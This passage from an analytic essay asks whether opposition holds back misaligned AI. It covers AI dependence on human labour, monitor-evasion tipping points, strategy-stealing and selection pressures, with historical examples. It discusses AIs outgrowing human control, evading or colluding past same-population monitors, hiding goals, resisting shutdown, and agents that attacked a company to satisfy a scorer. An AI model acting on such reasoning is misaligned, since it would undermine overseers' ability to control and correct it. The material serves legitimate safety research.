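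People also run the power grid and fix what breaks in a data centre. Software can handle many data-centre failures without them. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, mostly because of faulty hardware. Only three required significant manual intervention, and automated systems handled the rest. But those systems worked around broken parts, which people still had to replace.

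An AI therefore depends on some workers from day to day and on others only over several years. If power workers walked out and the grid failed, it would stop almost immediately. If the chip plants closed, it could go on using the chips it had. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, it would still have 59 per cent of them after five years, and that might be enough time to build a plant of its own.

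People also decide which research to pursue, which models to train, and whether a model can keep running at all. C is therefore very large for today's systems, since a model that openly declared a goal its developers rejected could lose any chance of pursuing it.

Only some people would keep this influence as AI became more independent. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from several identical groups, competition leaves each group with no more than it would get without a deal. An electrician who held out for better terms could lose the job to one of many others. ASML's engineers could hold out for much longer. In an example he computes, a small group that controls the chips and the industry behind them stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent, while everyone else falls behind much earlier unless the AI cares about them.

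Forecasts of when AI will stop depending on human cooperation are poor. The best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When they were asked about full automation of every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116. The two events are so similar that the 69-year gap mostly reflects the wording of the questions. A year earlier, the forecast for tasks had been 2060, and AI has progressed so quickly since 2023 that all these forecasts look outdated.

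An AI could stop needing people before it could do every job, because it doesn't need some jobs done, such as hairdressing. It could also surpass people at every kind of thinking and still need them for years while factories are built. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar describe a stage in which AI directs human workers before robots can replace them. At that stage, people would contribute little besides physical labour, but they could still stop the work by striking. Mohseni recommends tracking both how capable AI is and how much of its labour, chips and power still requires people.

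If people could foresee losing their influence over an AI, they would have a reason to act first. Suppose halting AI development now would leave people with 10 units of value and the AI with 20. Continuing would produce 200 in total, but an AI that had become independent would leave people only 5. People would therefore halt development, even though both sides would be better off if it continued and the AI gave people 15. The AI could promise the 15, but nobody could enforce the promise once the AI was independent. Mohseni concludes that any device for binding an AI to such promises is most likely to work if people build it while they can still halt development. If this problem is not solved, an AI might face its strongest opposition just before it becomes independent, while people can still stop it.

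### Opposition from other AIs

An AI that no longer needs people may still need other AIs or be threatened by them. If it depends on a chip factory run by another company's model, that model can refuse to supply it, so the AI would still face many of the problems of pursuing goals that others oppose.

Whether other AIs could keep a misaligned one in check depends on how many of them object. Mohseni considers a population in which aligned AIs leave people a share of their resources and misaligned ones keep everything. AIs that keep more grow faster, so misaligned ones spread unless somebody penalises them. If aligned AIs leave people 10 per cent, the average penalty on misaligned ones must be at least 10 per cent. Monitors who catch half the misaligned AIs and take half their resources impose an average penalty of 25 per cent, which is more than enough.

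The danger comes when the monitors are AIs from the same population, because misaligned monitors don't penalise other misaligned AIs. The penalty therefore shrinks as misaligned AIs become more common. In the example, they die out if they start below 60 per cent of the population and take over if they start above it.

| Share of misaligned AIs that monitors catch at first | Average penalty if they take half the resources | Misaligned share at which they take over |
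|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.5% | Any |
| 25% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 60% |
| 80% | 40% | 75% |

The model assumes that AIs grow according to the resources they keep. Developers could prevent this by choosing which models to copy. A misaligned AI might also find allies among other misaligned AIs, or AIs that don't care what happens to people. The ExploitGym agents all had the same task, so they are poor evidence about alliances between AIs with different goals.

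If several AIs wanted people's help, competition between them could raise people's share to at most 1 − θ, the whole value of what people contribute. When that value reaches zero, adding more AIs would not raise their share.

### Whether an independent AI would leave people alone

Barnett, who thinks property rights could keep a misaligned AI honest, also argues that an AI that doesn't need people has less reason to harm them. It doesn't need to force anyone to work for it, and if people can't threaten it, it gains nothing by striking first. People who wanted only food, housing and other goods might also be cheap to satisfy in an economy thousands of times larger.

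Mohseni accepts part of this. People would be no worse off if an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything they use. But they could lose without a war, because an AI that wanted ever more computing power could legally outbid them for land and electricity. The economist Noah Smith argues that people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited and it will be used for more valuable work. But he makes an exception for when AI competes with people for energy. If more energy means more AI, someone else may be willing to pay more for the energy that keeps people alive.

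Horses are a discouraging precedent for humans whose cooperation is no longer needed. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared without being attacked, because farmers with tractors and motor vehicles no longer needed them. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, are only an apparent counterexample. They descend from bacteria and have lived inside much larger cells for over a billion years, but Mohseni points out that those cells still need them, and that one microbe, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their job.

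Laws might protect people even after their labour loses its value, as they already protect many people who can't work. But someone has to enforce those laws, and if AI does, people are safe only if that AI cares about them or can't break the rules. Mohseni regards both as forms of alignment.

He also works out how much a fully independent AI would have to care. Let α be the weight it gives to people's welfare, with the rest going to its own goal, and let κ be what it could achieve for that goal with all the resources. On his scale people's welfare before AI is 0.63, and they can remain that well off only if

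α ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63).

With x_h at 0.1, an AI must give people's welfare a weight of at least 61 per cent when κ = 10, 94 per cent when κ = 100, and 99.4 per cent when κ = 1,000. These figures depend on how one measures the two sides' payoffs, so only the trend means much. The required weight rises because a more capable AI gives up more of what it wants with every acre it leaves to people, so it has to care more about them to be willing to leave it.

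The trend depends on the AI always wanting more resources. If its goal were one it could finish, such as proving a particular theorem, the required weight would stop rising. It would also level off if people's productivity grew as fast as the AI's capability. With κ and s both at 100, people would need only 1 per cent of the resources, and the required weight would still be 61 per cent. The disagreement with Barnett is largely about whether AIs will have goals they can satisfy, and how much of what people need would be used up in pursuing those goals. Nobody can yet settle either question by looking at existing systems.

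### How long a temporary handicap lasts

Even if opposition stops hurting an AI once it is independent, the earlier losses may have slowed it down. Suppose two AIs reinvest everything they produce. One meets no opposition and doubles in size every year. The other depends on people for a fifth of its output, and they refuse to help, so it grows by only 80 per cent a year. After three years it becomes independent and starts to double every year too.

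By then the unopposed AI is 2^3 = 8 times its original size and the opposed one is 1.8^3 = 5.8 times. The opposed AI needs about another five and a half months to reach 8 times. As long as both keep doubling, it stays that far behind and remains 27 per cent smaller than the unopposed one. The gap is more than 20 per cent, even though the opposed AI was losing only a fifth of its output each year, because it also lost the growth that this output would have produced.

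If the opposed AI had taken ten years to become independent, it would be only about a third of its rival's size and 18 months behind. The delay can also lengthen if growth slows. If both AIs grew by just 10 per cent a year after the first three years, the opposed one would need more than three years to reach 8.

Whether a delay of five and a half months matters depends on whether the two are competing for the same resources. It would matter little to an AI that wanted to count grains of sand on its own island. But if both wanted the same limited supply of land and energy, the first to reach it might take all of it, so a handicap could decide the outcome even years after it had ended.

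## Whether the costs fall on immoral goals or only on unpopular ones

People are more likely to oppose someone who wants to hurt them, and opposition can leave an agent permanently behind its rivals. This would lead moral agents to eventually outgrow immoral ones only if opposition falls mainly on immoral agents and sets them back more than morality sets back everyone else.

Suppose two bus companies compete in the same town. One replaces its brakes on time, which costs 4 per cent of its revenue, and the other does not. The careless company loses 12 per cent of its revenue because passengers hear about its brakes and stay away. The careful company loses another 5 per cent because local taxi drivers resent it and work against it. It still grows faster, because its total loss is 9 per cent and its rival's is 12. If the brakes cost 9 per cent, the careful company would lose 14 per cent, and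 the careless one would grow faster despite being less popular.

Write u for the share of its resources that an immoral agent loses to opposition, v for the share that a moral agent loses to opposition, and w for what the moral agent gives up by behaving morally. If the two are otherwise alike, the moral agent grows faster only when

u − v > w.

The costs of hiding a goal, losing help and losing legitimacy all go into u and v. These costs are large for some agents, but that alone doesn't make u bigger than v.

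### Good causes with powerful enemies

The Underground Railroad was a loose network of people who helped enslaved Americans escape to the free states and Canada before the Civil War. Its goal was good, yet in the slave states its members faced most of the problems that smugglers face. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, anyone who helped a runaway risked six months in prison and a $1,000 fine, even in the North. Some states punished helpers much more harshly. Kentucky imprisoned Calvin Fairbank, a minister, for about 17 years.

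Written records of escapes from slavery could lead to prison sentences, but the people who escaped often needed such records. In 1850 William Still, who worked for an anti-slavery society in Philadelphia, was interviewing a stranger when he realised that the man was his brother. Their mother had to leave him behind when she escaped about forty years earlier. Still began keeping detailed notes, which he had to hide, so that other families could find each other.

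The historian Eric Foner estimates in *Gateway to Freedom* (2015) that between 1,000 and 5,000 people a year escaped from slavery between 1830 and 1860. In 1860 the South still held nearly four million people in slavery. The Underground Railroad therefore achieved far less than its members wanted, and escapes were necessary only because others opposed their goal.

How much people who sheltered fugitives from slavery had to hide depended on where they lived. In Syracuse, New York, Jermain Loguen, who had escaped from slavery, let the newspapers advertise his house as a refuge. In Maryland the same advertisement would have led the authorities to him. His goal was equally good in both places, but neighbours and local authorities were less hostile to it in Syracuse. The suffragettes also went into hiding for a goal that most people now accept.

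### Wrongs with wide support

Some terrible goals have met little resistance from the people best placed to stop them. In *Backing Hitler* (2001), the historian Robert Gellately uses newspapers and police files to argue that ordinary Germans knew a good deal about the concentration camps and the persecution of Jews, and that many of them approved or went along. The Gestapo, the secret police, had only about 7,000 staff in 1937 for a country of more than 60 million. It could manage with so few partly because ordinary people did much of the surveillance unpaid, by reporting their neighbours.

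Other historians, including Richard Evans, think fear explains more of this apparent support. Nobody could ask Germans what they thought without putting them at risk, so it is hard to tell how many approved. But the persecution could meet little resistance even without the approval of a large share of the population. Jews made up less than 1 per cent of the German population in 1933, and the other 99 per cent could stay out of danger by doing nothing.

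The regime was more careful about killing disabled people, who had relatives all over Germany. It ran the programme in secret, but families became suspicious when official letters gave impossible causes of death, such as appendicitis in someone whose appendix had already been removed. In August 1941 Bishop Clemens von Galen condemned the killings in a sermon. Hitler ordered the gassings stopped later that month, after about 70,000 deaths, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients by starvation and injection. Historians disagree about how much the protests mattered, since the organisers had already reached their original target.

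If the protests did matter, they show that even this regime could lose support over a murder programme. They don't show that it lost support in proportion to the wrong, since killing Jews was just as wrong as killing disabled Germans but met far less public protest.

### Why harming people makes enemies

Opposition and immorality may still be linked over longer periods. A goal that harms many people gives them a reason to resist it, while one that takes their interests into account can win some of them over, so inclusive goals should gain more allies over time.

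In the American Civil War, for example, about 180,000 black soldiers served in the Union army, roughly a tenth of its total, and most came from slave states. Millions of black people lived in Confederate territory, but the Confederacy was fighting to keep them enslaved and could hardly arm them. Its congress did not vote to enlist black soldiers until March 1865, a few weeks before the main Confederate army surrendered.

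The Union had no such difficulty once it made emancipation one of its aims, but it had turned black volunteers away at the start of the war. It also had more people and more factories than the South, and might have won without black soldiers. The case shows that an immoral goal can lose an army many recruits, but it is weaker evidence that losing them decides wars.

Germany's defeat in 1945 also fits the pattern. By the end of 1941 Germany was at war with the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. They were fighting because Germany had threatened or attacked them or their allies, not to rescue the people it was murdering. A government that had murdered its own minorities but left its neighbours alone might have lasted much longer.

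The argument fails when neither the victims nor their allies can resist effectively. From 1885 King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo Free State as his own property and forced its people to collect rubber, while telling Europeans that he was there to help the Congolese. The Congolese resisted, but they had no votes in Belgium and little access to its newspapers. E. D. Morel, who worked for a shipping line, noticed that its ships brought back rubber and ivory from the Congo and took out mostly guns and ammunition, which suggested that nobody was paying the workers. He and others campaigned for years before Belgium took the colony from Leopold in 1908.

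People who haven't been born yet can't resist a plan that will harm them. If a town council buries chemical waste in drums that will leak in a hundred years, none of the victims can sue the council, and the residents who save money on their rates have a reason to support the plan.

Someone who tries to protect future people may meet resistance from people alive now. In 2018 the French government planned to raise fuel taxes, partly to reduce carbon emissions, and drivers in high-visibility vests blocked roads across the country until the government dropped the increase. Many of them had reasonable complaints about who would pay, but the future people who would have gained most from lower emissions couldn't argue for the tax.

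Opposition therefore depends on how many people a goal harms now, how much power they have, and whether they know about the harm. Immoral goals often provoke opposition because they harm many people who know about it and have the power to resist. A patient agent with an immoral goal can reduce opposition by choosing victims who are few, weak or far away, or by spreading the harm so thinly that nobody has much reason to object.

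### Copying a rival's strategy

A moral agent might keep up with an immoral rival by copying whatever works for the rival, then using what it gains for its own goals. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) assumes that humans can do this against an unaligned AI with similar resources, and gain about as much flexible influence over the long-run future as the AI does. Flexible influence, such as money, can be used for whatever people later decide they want.

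The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then follow that strategy, since an extra mark never hurts. The two players can't both be certain to win, so the second player has no such strategy.

Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest. If people split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group does as well as the AI does, the AI should end up with about 1 per cent of the influence. If opposition weakens an agent, the AI should end up with less than that, because people have strategies that it can't copy. They can announce what they want and ask for help, but if a misaligned AI does that, its developers may shut it down.

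Christiano makes one exception that works against small groups. A majority can copy a minority's strategy of working with people who share its goals, but the minority can't copy the majority's. In a hypothetical town of 100 traders, 10 want something that the other 90 reject. Each trader starts with 99 possible partners. If the two groups stop trading with each other, each trader in the minority loses 90 partners, while each trader in the majority loses only 10.

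| | Possible partners before | Possible partners after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader in the minority of 10 | 99 | 9 | 91% |
| Trader in the majority of 90 | 99 | 89 | 10% |

The arithmetic is the same whoever is in the right, so the exception that protects the town from the 10 traders if they are swindlers also protects slavery if they are abolitionists in a county of slaveholders. The exception is a good reason to expect an unaligned AI to do badly while it is heavily outnumbered by people who understand its goals, but it doesn't help moral minorities.

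Copying a strategy is also harder than it sounds. Jessica Taylor, whose *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* made the argument Christiano built on, notes that the right way to gather resources depends on facts such as an agent's location. If a prospector finds gold by digging 50 metres downstream of his cabin, a rival can't copy him by digging 50 metres downstream of hers. She needs to know why he chose that spot. Taylor thinks it is not obvious how to describe a strategy so that someone in another position could use it.

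The researcher Wei Dai raised a different problem in reply to Christiano. If people rely on an aligned AI to compete for them and it respects their mistakes, it will do worse than an unaligned AI that makes none. People may also not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that he had in mind an AI whose user asks it to make money and keep the user in control of the company, rather than one following an instruction as narrow as starting a car company because cars are profitable.

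Wei Dai replied that Christiano's earlier proposals described AIs with much narrower jobs, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that the narrow version made the AI seem safe while the broad one made it seem competitive. Christiano said that the narrow AIs were only a step in training, and that the AI that people eventually used would take account of everything its unaligned rivals knew about which resources were worth having. If such an AI is possible, people lose little by letting it act for them, but no AI is yet known to work this way.

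Some people may not try to compete. Christiano accepts that those who care little about the distant future will have less influence over it, but he worries that people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. They would be adding to its share instead of opposing it.

### What a moral agent gives up

In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith described several ways good values might put an agent at a disadvantage even if everyone is equally clever. An honest agent won't lie or steal when that would help it. If the quickest way to mine a metal is with forced labour, an agent that cares about the workers will mine it more slowly. An agent that wants to keep fragile human beings alive has to use resources to protect them, and an enemy can threaten those people to get what it wants.

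Other disadvantages have less to do with scruples. An agent that wants its successors to share its values has to spend effort ensuring that they do, while a rival that doesn't care can skip that effort. Some ideas may be easier to spread than others. An agent that stops to ask whether its plan is right may also act later than one that doesn't.

Carlsmith worries most about what he calls locust-like values. A locust wants only to grow and consume as fast as it can. A paperclip maximiser and a humanitarian racing to settle new galaxies could agree not to waste fuel, because each wants something left over at the end. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner, so nobody can offer it anything in exchange for slowing down. If wasting resources does make it faster, the humanitarian can keep up only by burning the resources she wanted to save.

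All of these belong in w, and together they could be large. Carlsmith concedes that he made his case easier by choosing the rival. An agent with some possible set of values would very likely beat any good agent, but that doesn't mean anyone will ever build it. A thief with a strict code of honour gives up some of the same opportunities as an honest woman.

Opposition also puts locusts at a disadvantage, because almost everyone else would have a reason to unite against an agent that wants to consume everything, such as the paperclip maximiser. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require people to prevent such agents from arising, or at least from growing powerful. He finds this frightening, because a government strong enough to stop every locust could also stop anyone else it disliked. In that case, v would rise along with u.

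A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that competition can reward goodness, because companies compete to give people what they want, and AI will spread through people choosing to buy it. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to what people want in proportion to how much money they have. If a thousand kind people have £100 each to spend and one cruel man has £1 million, the cruel man has ten times as much influence over what companies make as all of them combined. The audience member's argument still applies reasonably well to the bus company, since the passengers its brakes would hurt are its customers, but it does little for the people of the Congo, because they weren't the ones buying the rubber.

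Carlsmith also doubts that the success of free societies settles the question. They have done well for only about a century, against few competitors, and nobody knows how they would fare against forms of government that haven't been tried yet.

### When selection favours selfish AIs

A small difference between w and u − v can matter a great deal if it lasts, because losses compound, as they did for the opposed AI that ended up months behind its rival. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that this compounding will work against moral AIs. Natural selection needs only a population whose members vary, resemble earlier versions, and spread at different rates, and AI systems meet all three conditions. He expects selection to favour selfish systems, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend it.

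In one example, Hendrycks compares an AI that must never break the law with an AI that must never get caught breaking it. He expects the second to do better in general, because it can do everything the first can and can also break the law when nobody will notice. An AI that is hard to switch off will also outlast one that is easy to switch off, even if neither has survival as a goal. He concludes that it isn't enough for some developers to build unselfish AIs, because others will build less scrupulous AIs that outcompete the unselfish ones.

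The example assumes that the freedom to break the law is worth having. If each offence gains an AI 10 but carries a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 200, the expected fine is 20. An AI that can't resist the temptation then ends up, on average, 10 worse off per offence than one that obeys the law. A careful lawbreaker would avoid such offences and break the law only when it was safe. Obeying the law is therefore the better policy only if the authorities leave very few safe opportunities to break it.

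*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* disputes that selection favours selfish AIs. Animals evolved to compete for food and mates, but people keep the AI systems that are useful to them, so selection should produce systems that are submissive and eager to please. The danger on this view is flattery, since a chatbot that agrees with everything may push someone with unrealistic beliefs further from reality.

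This is a fair description of how people choose chatbots, but an AI can be useful to a customer without being good, as one that designs better landmines is to a landmine factory. Hendrycks also notes that an AI can spread by only seeming useful. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly trying to satisfy an automated scorer, and they harmed another company without any apparent wish to dominate anyone.

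In Mohseni's model of a mixed population, misaligned AIs spread unless monitors penalise them enough. Write x_a for the share of resources that aligned AIs leave to people, q for the chance that monitors catch a misaligned AI, and σ for the fraction of its resources that they take. Misaligned AIs spread when

σq < x_a.

The comparison is the same as for the bus companies, with σq as the loss from opposition and x_a as the loss from behaving well. If aligned AIs leave people 10 per cent of their resources, and monitors catch half the misaligned AIs and take 40 per cent of theirs, the misaligned ones lose an average of 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent. That is more than the aligned ones give up, so the aligned ones spread.

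If the monitors come from the same population, the chance of catching a misaligned AI falls from q₀, when nearly all the monitors are aligned, to q₀(1 − z) when a share z of the population is misaligned. The two kinds of AI then grow equally fast when

z = 1 − x_a/(σq₀).

With the same numbers, this tipping point is 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Aligned AIs give away 10 per cent. If 30 per cent of the AIs are misaligned, the average penalty is 14 per cent, so the misaligned AIs die out. If 60 per cent are misaligned, the penalty is 8 per cent, so they take over.

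An awkward feature of the formula is that generosity makes aligned AIs easier to displace.

| Share that aligned AIs leave to people | Misaligned share above which misaligned AIs take over |
|---|---|
| 5% | 75% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 15% | 25% |
| 20% or more | Any |

An AI that left people a fifth of everything would be the best of these for people while it lasted, but it would have no protection from even a few misaligned rivals. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they monitor. If these monitors keep catching half of the misaligned AIs, the penalty stays at 20 per cent however common those AIs become, and an aligned population that leaves people 10 per cent is safe.

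Aligned AIs can also undermine each other. If a woman visits her elderly mother every day, her brother may visit less often because he knows their mother has company, even though he loves her too. Similarly, Mohseni shows that when several AIs care about people, each would prefer that another provide for them. The AIs that care most give the most and so grow more slowly. If even one AI with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to its pre-AI level or lower, even if another AI is very generous.

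### Penalties that hit the wrong target

Mohseni's monitors never punish an aligned AI by mistake. Real opposition also punishes people with moral goals, as it did those who ran the Underground Railroad. Suppose the monitors punish half the misaligned AIs and, by mistake, 30 per cent of the aligned ones, taking 40 per cent of an AI's resources each time. Misaligned AIs then lose 20 per cent on average. Aligned AIs lose 12 per cent and give another 10 per cent to people, which leaves them worse off. A larger penalty could reverse this, but only because misaligned AIs are punished more often. If both kinds were punished equally often, no penalty would be large enough to make aligned AIs better off.

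Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a similar result for rewards. In their model, helping people costs an AI a fraction c of its growth. People reward AIs with extra resources worth B, and they judge correctly whether an AI has helped with probability s. Helpful AIs get the reward with probability s and selfish ones get it by mistake with probability 1 − s, so helping raises an AI's expected reward by (2s − 1)B. Selection favours AIs that always help when

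(2s − 1)B ≥ c.

If helping costs 10 per cent and the reward is 20 per cent, people have to judge correctly at least three times in four. If they are only guessing, they reward selfish AIs as often as helpful ones, so selection favours AIs that never help, however large the reward is. Helpful AIs may make people richer and better able to support AI in general, but selfish AIs benefit from that support just as much.

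Lo and Zhao also find that some helpfulness can survive even if it brings no reward in ordinary times. Thousands of copies of a model may fail together, for example when someone finds a flaw they all share. People then decide which ones to restore. A family of copies that never helps anyone could disappear at the first such failure, while one that always helps would survive it but grow slowly the rest of the time. The family that grows fastest in the long run mixes the two behaviors.

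The mixture may contain very little help. Suppose a shared failure happens in 2 per cent of training cycles, helping carries a 10 per cent penalty, and the copies can't restore themselves. If people always restore the right copies, selection favours helping 20 per cent of the time. That falls to about 8 per cent if people judge correctly 90 per cent of the time, and to zero if they judge correctly less than about 86 per cent of the time. Copies that can restore themselves have even less reason to help.

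Someone also has to check which AIs have helped. This takes time and money, while everyone benefits from the better behaviour it produces, so each person would do better to leave it to others. Lo and Zhao show that checking can die out for this reason. Even if checkers get some private benefit, the habit survives only when enough people already have it, because a few checkers can't change how AIs behave.

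Harsher penalties don't always help either. A driver who faces a £100 fine will probably pull over for the police, but one who faces ten years in prison may try to get away. Lo and Zhao find that when people judge imperfectly, penalties have to be strong enough that AIs don't gain by being selfish, but not so strong that they do better by faking good behaviour or evading control. They also find that good behaviour established under such controls tends to fade once people lift them, unless people keep rewarding it.
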